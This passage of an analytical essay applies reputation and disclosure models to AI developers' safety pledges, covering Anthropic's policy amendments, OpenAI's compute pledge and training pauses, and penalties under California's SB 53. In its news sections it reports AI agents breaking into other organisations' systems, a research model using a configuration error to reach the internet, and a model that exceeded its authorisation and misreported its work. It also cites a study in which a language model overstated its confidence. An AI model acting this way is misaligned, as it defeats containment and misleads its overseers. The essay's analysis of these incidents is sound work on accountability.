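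A little uncertainty about what the firm can do removes this outcome. Suppose that in 1% of periods the firm can only exert high effort, perhaps because inspectors are visiting, and in another 1% it can only exert low effort. An honest firm must then sometimes make the ambitious promise, so customers can't treat that promise as proof that the firm is opportunistic. If costs are low half the time, a very patient firm in the paper's example is guaranteed a payoff of at least 0.46 per period, compared with 0.5 if customers believed every promise.

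By analogy, a committed developer might publish a vague safety policy because the industry's boldest pledges come from companies that don't mean them, and it doesn't want to be mistaken for one of those companies. A law or large contract that occasionally forced developers to make specific, demanding pledges could make bold pledges respectable again.

Concern for reputation can also make advice to governments less informative. Wolitzky's lecture describes a model by Stephen Morris in which an adviser may share the listener's aims or may want the same decision whatever the facts. If both kinds of adviser care much more about their influence next time than about the current decision, their first advice carries no information. An honest engineer who thinks a proposed AI rule is pointless might not say so, for fear of being mistaken for a company lobbyist, who would call the rule pointless whether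 it was or not.

### Do shorter memories help?

Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, varied how many of the mechanic's recent visits motorists can see. If they see a long but limited stretch, the market still fails. Motorists who see a run of engine replacements stop hiring the mechanic, and later motorists, who can't see the replacements, stay away because nobody else is hiring, an effect Sperisen calls an echo. If motorists see only a few visits, a good mechanic does the right repair every time, but nobody learns enough to avoid a bad one. Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, concludes that no intermediate number of visible visits gives motorists useful information without tempting the mechanic to do the wrong repair.

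Word of mouth does better. Suppose each motorist has a one-in-three chance of hearing about the latest visit, a one-in-nine chance of hearing about the one before, and so on, so that each visit reaches half a later customer on average. If word spreads less than roughly this much, a good mechanic ignores his reputation and does the right repair, while a few well-informed motorists avoid bad mechanics. Lorecchio and Monte (2023), in *Bad reputation with simple rating systems*, find that simple designed ratings can also improve on both full memory and no memory.

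An archive of developers' pledges that records every dropped precaution without the reason for dropping it gives honest developers a motive to keep useless precautions. This complicates the case for such archives.

### When should silence count as bad news?

Theoretical results are much more hopeful when a seller, unlike the mechanic, can prove the relevant fact but is free to withhold it. In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) both showed that buyers should assume the worst of a seller who keeps quiet.

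Suppose every developer has a security score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally likely, and a developer can publish its score or hide it but can't forge it. If nobody published, observers would assume an average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Those still hiding their scores would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish as well. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing.

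Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows why this often fails. Observers may not know whether a developer has anything to disclose. If half of all developers have never measured their security, those that scored badly can stay silent, and observers can't tell them from those with no score. In this example, every developer with a score below 41 stays silent. That threshold falls to 24 if only 10% of developers have no score, and to 9 if only 1% have none.

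A developer that expects a bad result therefore has a reason not to look for it. If it doesn't know the result, it can keep quiet with a clear conscience, and observers can't hold its silence against it for long.

### How the 2026 incidents came out

In the summer of 2026, several developers admitted, under different degrees of pressure, that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI had the least choice because outsiders already knew there was something to explain. Hugging Face, the company its agents had broken into, had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July.

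Anthropic published its own three cases on its website on 30 July, after the review of old test runs described earlier. It declined to name the organisations, which makes the account harder to check. The disclosure was also a little less voluntary than it looks, because observers had learned from OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier that such incidents happen. Once they suspect that every developer has had one, they have less reason to take a developer's silence as a sign that it has had none.

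Google took longer to disclose its cases. KTVU reports that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, and that Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Google may have known since May and stayed silent while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came forward, or it may have discovered the cases only in September and had nothing to disclose until then. Dye's model addresses this uncertainty, and knowing when Google discovered the cases would do more to resolve it than any further detail about the incidents. Google's confirmation is weak evidence of candour, since even an opportunistic developer will usually confirm a story that a newspaper is about to print.

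Sometimes outsiders don't know which developer is responsible for an incident, so no single developer's silence is very suspicious. For example, when AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce wrote that the agents' tactics were consistent with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but that it did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

### Honest, but can they do the job?

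When a developer admits a problem, it gives good evidence of its honesty but also looks less competent. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model this conflict for AI agents, not for the companies that build them. An agent knows whether it will probably succeed at a task and reports high or low confidence. The user, who is unsure of the agent's honesty and ability, pays it to do the task or does it herself. If every dishonest agent claims high confidence, a report of low confidence proves that the agent is honest. It also makes the agent look less able, because more able agents face fewer tasks that they will probably fail.

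The same reasoning applies to a developer that has pledged to report its incidents. Suppose observers think it is 50% likely to be committed to the pledge and, independently, 60% likely to be good at containing its models. A developer that is good at containment has an incident in 20% of generations, and one that is less good has an incident in 60%. Committed developers report every incident, and opportunistic ones report none.

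| What observers believe | At the start | After an admission | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is committed | 50% | 100% | 39% |
| It is capable | 60% | 33% | 66% |
| It is both | 30% | 33% | 29% |

Whether the admission helps the developer depends on the audience. A recruit who mainly wants an honest employer should now prefer the developer to a silent rival, while a hospital that needs its AI systems to stay contained should prefer the rival. Someone who needs both honesty and reliable containment should slightly favour the developer that made the admission, although its 33% chance of having both is still too low to justify trust in the running game.

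These figures assume that opportunists never confess, but some would if they saw how much a confession improved the first row. They would choose something small and embarrassing that had little to do with containment. Observers should therefore give more credit for an admission that seriously damages the developer making it.

Arghal and colleagues find that consistent honesty can't be sustained in their game, because users who expected it would blame every failed task on bad luck. When a single failure could ruin an agent's reputation, patient agents exaggerate only some of the time, but more often when users trust them more. When the researchers put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chances of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. A developer with an excellent reputation might also be tempted to exaggerate, because observers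 are more willing to blame its accidents on bad luck.

### Warnings that rivals don't believe

Developers can also disclose evidence that AI is dangerous, but a rival may suspect them of exaggerating the risk to slow everyone else down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (ICML 2026) describes two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

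In the model, both laboratories set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. It also finds that a laboratory can undermine trust in any evidence the two share if it discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe.

A warning quickly becomes weaker evidence when the laboratory selects which results to show, as in this example, which is not from the paper. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. A test gives an alarming result 50% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it isn't. Three alarming results from three tests would raise the rival's estimate to 93%. If the laboratory ran ten tests and chose three alarming results to show, the estimate should rise to about 60%, and if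 it ran 30, to only 16%. A rival that doesn't know how many tests the laboratory ran has to guess, and will probably guess high if it already distrusts the laboratory. The rival should discount the results just as much if an honest laboratory picks out its most worrying ones in good faith.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. This is a reason to share the test along with the result. It also means the laboratory furthest ahead, which may be the first to see a new danger, will have the most trouble convincing the others.

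### Effort that shows

A developer can also improve its reputation by moving effort from work that outsiders can't see to work that they can. Suppose it can split 100 hours between safety tests that it will publish and internal security that outsiders won't notice. If the protection from each kind of work equals the square root of the hours spent on it, an even split gives a total of 14.1 units. A developer that cares only about appearances spends all 100 hours on the published tests and gets 10 units.

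Observers who reward visible effort can still make the public safer, even though they make the developer's safety work less efficient. If nobody were watching and the developer spent only 40 hours on safety, it would get 8.9 units even with a perfect split. The risk is greatest for precautions that no visible work can replace, such as guarding model weights against theft.

Observers also tend to avoid whoever brings them bad news. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Demand also depended on how often a firm failed other people's cars. A developer that searches hard for incidents and publishes them risks losing customers, as a strict inspector does.

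Candour would be easier to reward if developers reported on fixed dates how many test runs they had reviewed, even when they found no incidents. Observers could then tell whether a developer had found nothing or hadn't looked, and a missing report would be a bad sign. They could also compare the number of incidents with the number of runs reviewed.

A developer that cares about its reputation has reason to admit an incident only if customers react less harshly to an admission than to exposure. Suppose it loses 1 unit of business if it admits an incident, and 3 units if it hides the incident and is found out. It does better to admit the incident only if the chance of exposure is above one in three. If customers halved the penalty for admitting, a chance above one in six would be enough.

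A customer who needs a supplier only this year has little reason to stay with a developer that has just admitted a problem. She has learned that the developer is probably less capable than she thought, and a competitor that has admitted nothing looks safer. An insurer or government department that will deal with the industry for decades has more reason to stay, because it also benefits from future admissions.

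## What have AI developers' pledges from 2023 to 2026 revealed?

Some of AI developers' public safety promises are now old enough to check against what the companies did. The broadest check so far covers eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These included red-teaming (having people attack the models to find flaws), protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what the models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

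The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect how little each company had to change when it signed.

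A low score is hard to interpret because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven in private and scored nothing for them. At least ten companies scored zero for protecting model weights, but a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. (The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has a score of zero in one place and full marks in another.)

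High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many because they don't make models that produce either. All 16 companies had described their models' capabilities, which they would presumably have done anyway to attract customers.

The study therefore measures the public evidence of what companies did, and it gives the same credit for a promise that was easy to keep as for one that was hard. An observer who wants to know a developer's type has to follow individual pledges from their wording to their outcome. A developer can keep a pledge when doing so requires a sacrifice, keep it when doing so is easy, break it, or amend it before it would constrain the developer. The running game leaves out amendment. A developer that amends a pledge in time hasn't broken it, but observers can't learn whether the developer would have kept the original.

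### The safety level Anthropic promised to define

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, consisted mainly of conditional pledges. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would need stricter safeguards. Each set of safeguards had a numbered AI Safety Level (ASL). The policy defined levels 2 and 3, and Anthropic promised "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Before training a level 3 model, the company was to define the capabilities that would trigger level 4 and the tests that would warn it when a model was getting close.

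In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. By then, its policy described the capabilities for level 4 but not the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website didn't mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page did.

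On this account, Anthropic amended the promise about seven months before releasing the model that would have tested it. A customer who read only the current policy would not have seen that the release breached the 2023 version. Anthropic had a respectable reason for the change, since it is hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. But it could have given that reason prominently, and amending a promise quietly reflects worse on a developer than amending it openly.

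Anthropic did keep the more substantial pledge, to have the level 3 safeguards in place, and did so before it was sure that the model required them. It later wrote that it had managed this at "reasonable costs", which suggests that keeping the pledge required relatively little sacrifice.

### Removing the pledge to pause

In the best-known part of the policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

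The pledge had never been absolute. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a loophole in the earlier versions. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version broadened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The pledge had therefore come to depend on rivals' conduct well before Anthropic dropped it.

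Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's existing safeguards stay in the first group, but protecting model weights from theft by governments moves to the second. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals didn't match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), summarising an article in TIME, says that for a delay, Anthropic must now believe both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

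Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic makes the same argument in a passage of its policy quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argues there that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

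In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals, partly claiming inability in the sense used earlier. It had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. The company also doubted that it could meet the highest levels alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which called the strongest grade of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

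Anthropic said its old policy also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

In its announcement, the company described the change as a restructuring "before we reach these higher levels", so by its own account it amended the pledge before the pledge would have constrained it.

### What critics made of the change

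AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' commitments, had already suggested an answer to Kaplan's argument. It wrote that if a safeguard is useful only when every leading developer adopts it, a developer should promise to adopt it once it has assurance that the others will, and should explain what would count as assurance. Such a pledge would bind the developer exactly when Kaplan's objection no longer applied. Version 3.0 goes part of the way, because Anthropic undertakes to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost, but the strictest measures remain recommendations.

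Williams and Freund worried most about losing the pause as a signal. If Anthropic had stopped work, governments would have had good reason to believe the danger was serious. A report calling the risk unacceptable would be much less convincing if the company then released the model anyway. They still came to view the update more favourably, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. They preferred an honest policy to a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

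Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion in harsher terms. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he called the change a broken commitment but thought that breaking it officially now showed more integrity than breaking it silently later, especially just before a release.

People also disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies. One commenter under the LessWrong copy of the post wrote that in almost every conversation he had about the policy, Anthropic employees had told him that it was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. If recruits and customers heard the same thing, they trusted Anthropic because of a firmer pledge than the written one, and the company benefited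 from the difference whether or not anyone intended it to.

Pressure from the US government probably didn't cause the amendment, although the two came in the same week. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reports that the US defence secretary gave Anthropic until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its models or risk losing its government contract. But an outside reviewer, Chris Painter of METR, had already read an early draft, and Anthropic had dated one of the goals that accompanied the new policy 19 February. Within days, the company gave up one restriction on itself and defended others in a clash with the Pentagon, which Amodei later listed among the things that had cost Anthropic commercially.

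Version 3.0 replaced the pause pledge with regular risk reports and a list of non-binding public goals. One goal was to build an internal method for defeating Anthropic's own safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. That counts in its favour, particularly as it had expressed only moderate confidence of succeeding. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared the result itself. An opportunistic developer would also keep a promise to do something useful that it could already do.

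### Computing power and a late report

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team working on this never received close to that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. When Jan Leike resigned, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it.

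In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on superintelligence alignment over the next four years. It seems to have broken this pledge, though outsiders can't prove it because OpenAI never explained how it would measure the 20% and doesn't publish how it divides computing power between projects. The four years also don't end until July 2027, and the pledge has become easier to keep because OpenAI has bought far more computing power since 2023. If the company announced next summer that it had met the target, observers should give it little credit, because providing the computing power would have been better evidence of commitment when it was scarce and the Superalignment team was asking for it.

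At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. They also promised to be open about how they were carrying this out. By Williams and Freund's count, only 12 companies had published such a framework by March 2026, so at least four of the signatories had not. Publishing a framework is also the easy part, because a company doesn't have to do anything expensive until a model reaches one of the limits.

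Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over its promise of openness. Google made the model, then its best, available in late March 2025 but published no safety report on it for weeks. The first version, published in April, had little detail, according to Obsolete. Google explained the delay by calling the release experimental, although the public could already use the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The commitments set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so both sides could defend their reading.

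The two-type model doesn't easily explain why a developer would miss a report that takes so little work to write, because even an opportunistic developer keeps the pledges that are easy to keep. Perhaps this pledge was harder to keep than it looked, if finishing the report first would have meant delaying an AI model while rivals released theirs. Or Google may have been disorganised. Neither explanation proves that Google would break a more important pledge, but an observer should worry about a company that can't coordinate a release with its safety report.

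### OpenAI stops, and starts again

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets out what the company must do when a model reaches certain levels of danger. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the highest danger level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing development of one of its own models because of such concerns.

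Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, models learn from rewards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after meeting new security requirements. The pause came after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety work.

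OpenAI said that the new safeguards had come at "great cost", but it gave no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million, which is trivial for a company of this size. The delay to its models may have cost far more. To estimate that cost, outsiders would need to know how long OpenAI would have taken to develop the models without the delay.

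A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October but that OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks observers couldn't have known from its announcements that the pause was over. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems but had not verified that the company had fixed them.

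In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026). The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

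These are the clearest cases in the record of a developer giving something up because of its own safety standards, but they are weaker evidence of OpenAI's type than they first appear. After a break-in that made headlines, even a developer that cared only about profit would have wanted to secure its systems to prevent another. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product for the business customers OpenAI wants.

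OpenAI was rewriting the framework in the same month it invoked it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This raises the question of whether the new text would have required the same slowdown. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews that slow its releases, which is encouraging if OpenAI still applies them to a release that matters more to it.

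David Robinson, who led the drafting of the current framework, has since resigned from OpenAI. In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz, he wrote that the companies building AI weren't being nearly careful enough and that observers need to look deeper than specific rules. He knew from the inside how OpenAI applied its rules, so his departure should offset some of the credit an outsider gives the company for having followed them.

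### How much should each outcome count?

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is committed. The table shows how the outcome of one pledge would change her estimate. The probabilities in the table are assumptions, because there are far too few cases to estimate them. Until now, a committed developer was one that would keep its pledge no matter what. Here it occasionally breaks a pledge it is unable to keep, and sometimes amends one it has come to consider a mistake.

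| Outcome | Chance if the developer is committed | Chance if it is opportunistic | Reputation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If the pledge becomes expensive:* | | | |
| Kept at a cost | 75% | 20% | 79% |
| Amended before it would bind | 20% | 50% | 29% |
| Broken | 5% | 30% | 14% |
| *If the pledge stays cheap:* | | | |
| Kept | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The last row covers most of the promises that Wang and colleagues counted, as well as the frameworks that companies published after Seoul. A developer could keep 50 such promises without changing the observer's mind.

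OpenAI's promise of computing power belongs in the third row if Fortune's sources were right. An observer who is 75% sure they were right, and who would learn nothing if they were wrong, lowers the developer's reputation from 50% to about 23%.

The first row overstates the evidence from OpenAI's August pause, because the break-in gave every type of developer a reason to stop. If a committed developer would have paused in 95% of such cases and an opportunistic one in 80%, the pause raises the reputation only to 54%. Calling off GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI could have released the model and tried to fix it afterwards. If a committed developer would have called it off in 90% of such cases and an opportunistic one in 60%, the reputation rises to 60% from the same starting point.

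If Anthropic's two amendments were independent, together they would lower a reputation of 50% to 14%, as much as one breach would. But the company made both because it had promised in advance to do something about the higher safety levels and then found this harder than expected. An observer should therefore count the second amendment for less than the first, though the pause pledge was much more important than the other pledge.

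In this table, an amendment damages a developer's reputation less than a breach does, so an opportunistic developer that expects to break a pledge should amend it first. If all opportunistic developers did this, they would amend 80% of their expensive pledges and break none. An amendment would then lower a developer's reputation to 20% instead of 29%, even for honest developers that had good reasons for changing their policies.

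### When circumstances explain the amendment

Kaplan argued that Anthropic's situation had changed but its values had not. If rivals are racing ahead and governments won't intervene, even a sincere developer might think it pointless to stop alone. If, for example, a committed developer would amend the pledge 60% of the time in these conditions and an opportunistic one 70% of the time, an amendment lowers a reputation of 50% only to 46%.

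The observer may not know whether conditions are this bad. If she thinks bad and ordinary conditions are equally likely for both types of developer, an amendment lowers the developer's reputation to 40%. It also raises her estimate of the probability that conditions are bad from 50% to 65%, because both types amend more often in bad conditions.

She can look for evidence about the conditions from sources other than the developer's own defence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. They ran companies that would have had to slow down, so this isn't independent evidence. Later events are weak evidence against their claim. OpenAI stopped some of its training in August and still released a competitive model in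 November, and Anthropic itself could spare six weeks before its next training run. But a few weeks' delay is much easier to survive than a pause with no end date, which the old policy could have required.

Kaplan's explanation protects the developer's reputation for sincerity. But even an observer who completely accepts it should rely less on the developer's other expensive pledges, because the circumstances that excuse this amendment will also excuse the next one. Suppose that in bad conditions, a committed developer keeps such a pledge 35% of the time and an opportunistic one 10% of the time. A developer with a reputation of 46% would then have about a 22% chance of keeping its next pledge, compared with about 48% for a developer with a reputation of 50% in ordinary conditions.

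According to Semafor, one Anthropic board member described the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the running game, however, a developer earns the commitment payoff by being unable to back out of its commitment.

### Would they have done it anyway?

In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, including its removal of the pause pledge and its huge spending on computing power. Amodei replied with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law, its strict filters against biological misuse, its delay of Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. He defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these actions were expensive but adds that some of what forced the company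 to act wasn't obvious to the public.

Longer lists would not settle this, because each item has at least two explanations and outsiders rarely know which one is correct. They also don't know what a developer would have done without its pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment separately from what they were already doing. Such reports would help to identify pledges that required no change, although companies would have good reason to exaggerate.

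The record also can't show whether a developer's type changed or its incentives did, as they may when it goes public or restructures. A customer deciding whether to trust the developer today doesn't need to know which changed, but someone predicting whether its newest promises will last would reach a different conclusion in each case.

Observers sometimes disagree about what a developer did. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models in November, while ABC News reported that it had delayed the start of training for its next model. These would be different sacrifices, so an observer who read only one account could easily misjudge how much the company had given up.

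The new promise to stop is harder to check than the one Anthropic removed. The old policy named capability levels and required the company to say what safeguards each one needed, although the tests turned out to be ambiguous. In his November essay, Amodei calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. The promise to stop that follows names no test or threshold, so the company will never have to amend it, and outsiders could not tell if it had been broken.

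## Can penalties make a pledge credible without reputation?

No court could penalise a developer for breaking a promise as vague as Anthropic's promise to stop. But if a pledge is specific enough to break, a large enough penalty can make even an opportunistic developer keep it. In the running game, the developer gains 1 by breaking its pledge. If a breach leads to a penalty *F* with probability *d*, keeping the pledge is at least as profitable when

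*d* × *F* ≥ 1

If a company pledges to publish a safety report by a fixed date, anyone can see whether the report has appeared. The chance of punishment, *d*, might then be 90%, and a penalty of just over 1.1 is enough. A pledge to give a safety team a fifth of the company's computing power is much harder to check. If *d* is only 5%, the penalty has to be at least 20, which equals ten generations of the payoff from keeping the pledge and being trusted.

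With a penalty slightly above this minimum, an opportunistic developer keeps its pledge even in the last generation and even if everyone knows its type. Keeping the pledge is then in the developer's short-term interest, so the theorem that safety reputations fade doesn't apply, because it covers only conduct that goes against that interest.

But both types of developer then keep the pledge, so even after ten years of perfect compliance, observers have learned nothing about whether the developer would keep pledges that the penalty doesn't cover, or what it would do if legislators repealed the penalty.

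A penalty too small to make a pledge credible alone can still help reputation do so. When observers see every breach and never forgive one, an opportunistic developer needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep an ordinary pledge. If each breach also carries an expected court penalty of 0.6, a discount factor of 0.2 is enough. The penalty reduces the immediate gain to 0.4 and makes it less profitable to keep breaking pledges after losing observers' trust. This could make a difference to a developer that expects only two or three more generations to matter.

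### Fining developers that kept their word

The condition above assumes that only developers that break their pledges pay a fine. A regulator that relies on noisy reports will also fine some that kept them. Suppose it imposes a fine after every bad report, and reports are clean 90% of the time after a kept pledge and 50% after a broken one. A breach raises the chance of a fine by 40 percentage points, so the fine has to be at least 2.5 to deter one. A developer that keeps every pledge will pay that fine in one generation out of ten, which leaves it with 1.75 per generation on average instead of 2.

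If a report is clean 85% of the time even after a breach, the fine has to be at least 20. A developer that keeps its pledges would then pay an average of 2 per generation in fines, which is everything it earns by being trusted. It would do better to make no pledge and earn 1 without being trusted. A regulator therefore can't always make up for poor evidence by raising the fine. It needs evidence that a careful developer would rarely produce, such as a written instruction to skip a test.

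### When the prize grows

A fixed penalty also loses its effect as the gain from breaking a pledge grows. Suppose the penalty is 20 and the gain doubles with each generation, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the chance of punishment is 50%, the expected penalty is 10, which is enough to deter a breach in the first four generations but not the fifth. If the chance is 5%, the expected penalty is 1, which is just enough for the first generation. Making punishment ten times as likely therefore protects the pledge for only three more generations.

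Slow courts raise the required penalty further. If a case takes two generations and the developer's effective discount factor is 0.675, as in the earlier example of a contest that may soon be over, the developer gives the penalty less than half its full weight. At a 50% chance of punishment, deterring a gain of 1 would then take a penalty of about 4.4, instead of the 2 needed if punishment were immediate.

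### Letting developers choose to be punishable

Legislators could penalise all risky development, or only risky development by companies that have promised to be careful. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares the two policies in a model of an AI race. Two developers compete for a large prize that takes about 100 rounds of work to win. Safe development costs more, while unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast but may cause a disaster that wipes out the unsafe developer's gains.

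With Han and colleagues' main payoffs and a 60% risk of disaster, two safe developers each earn about 51 per round and two unsafe ones about 31. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one earns about 61 and leaves its rival with less than 1, so each is tempted to cut corners even though both would be better off if both were safe. This conflict exists when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers in the model choose safety without any penalty. Below it, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so Han and colleagues count unsafe development as the better outcome.

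Before the race, each developer can offer to sign an agreement to develop safely, which takes effect only if both sign. There are five strategies:

- sign and develop safely, but leave the punishing of cheats to others
- sign, develop safely and punish a partner that cheats
- sign and cheat
- refuse to sign and develop unsafely
- refuse to sign but develop safely anyway

The first two strategies develop unsafely if the other side won't sign the pledge. In the main example, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer. Punishing a partner also slows the punisher. In another version, an outside institution does the punishing.

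The simulations use a population of 100 developers that imitate successful strategies. When the risk is low and punishment is effective and does little harm to the punisher, punishing everyone who develops unsafely suppresses risk-taking that is beneficial in the model. Voluntary agreements avoid this because developers that don't sign are free to take risks. When the risk is in the middle range and punishing does a lot of harm to the punisher, punishing everyone who develops unsafely still leaves a lot of unsafe development, and agreements reduce it. A developer that refuses to sign can't exploit a careful rival, because the rival won't be careful without an agreement. The results are similar when an institution does the punishing.

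The case against blanket punishment depends on the model's assumption that a disaster destroys the developer's own gains and harms nobody else. Under that assumption, speed is still the better outcome at a 30% risk of disaster. If the public also suffered, the range in which unsafe development is the better outcome would shrink or disappear. The model also assumes that the punisher always notices cheating. Its most useful feature for policy is perhaps that it punishes developers by slowing them down. The loss from a slowdown grows with the size of the prize, whereas a fine stays the same.

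### What the laws penalise

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of a developer's promises enforceable. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. According to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), a large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and certain false statements.

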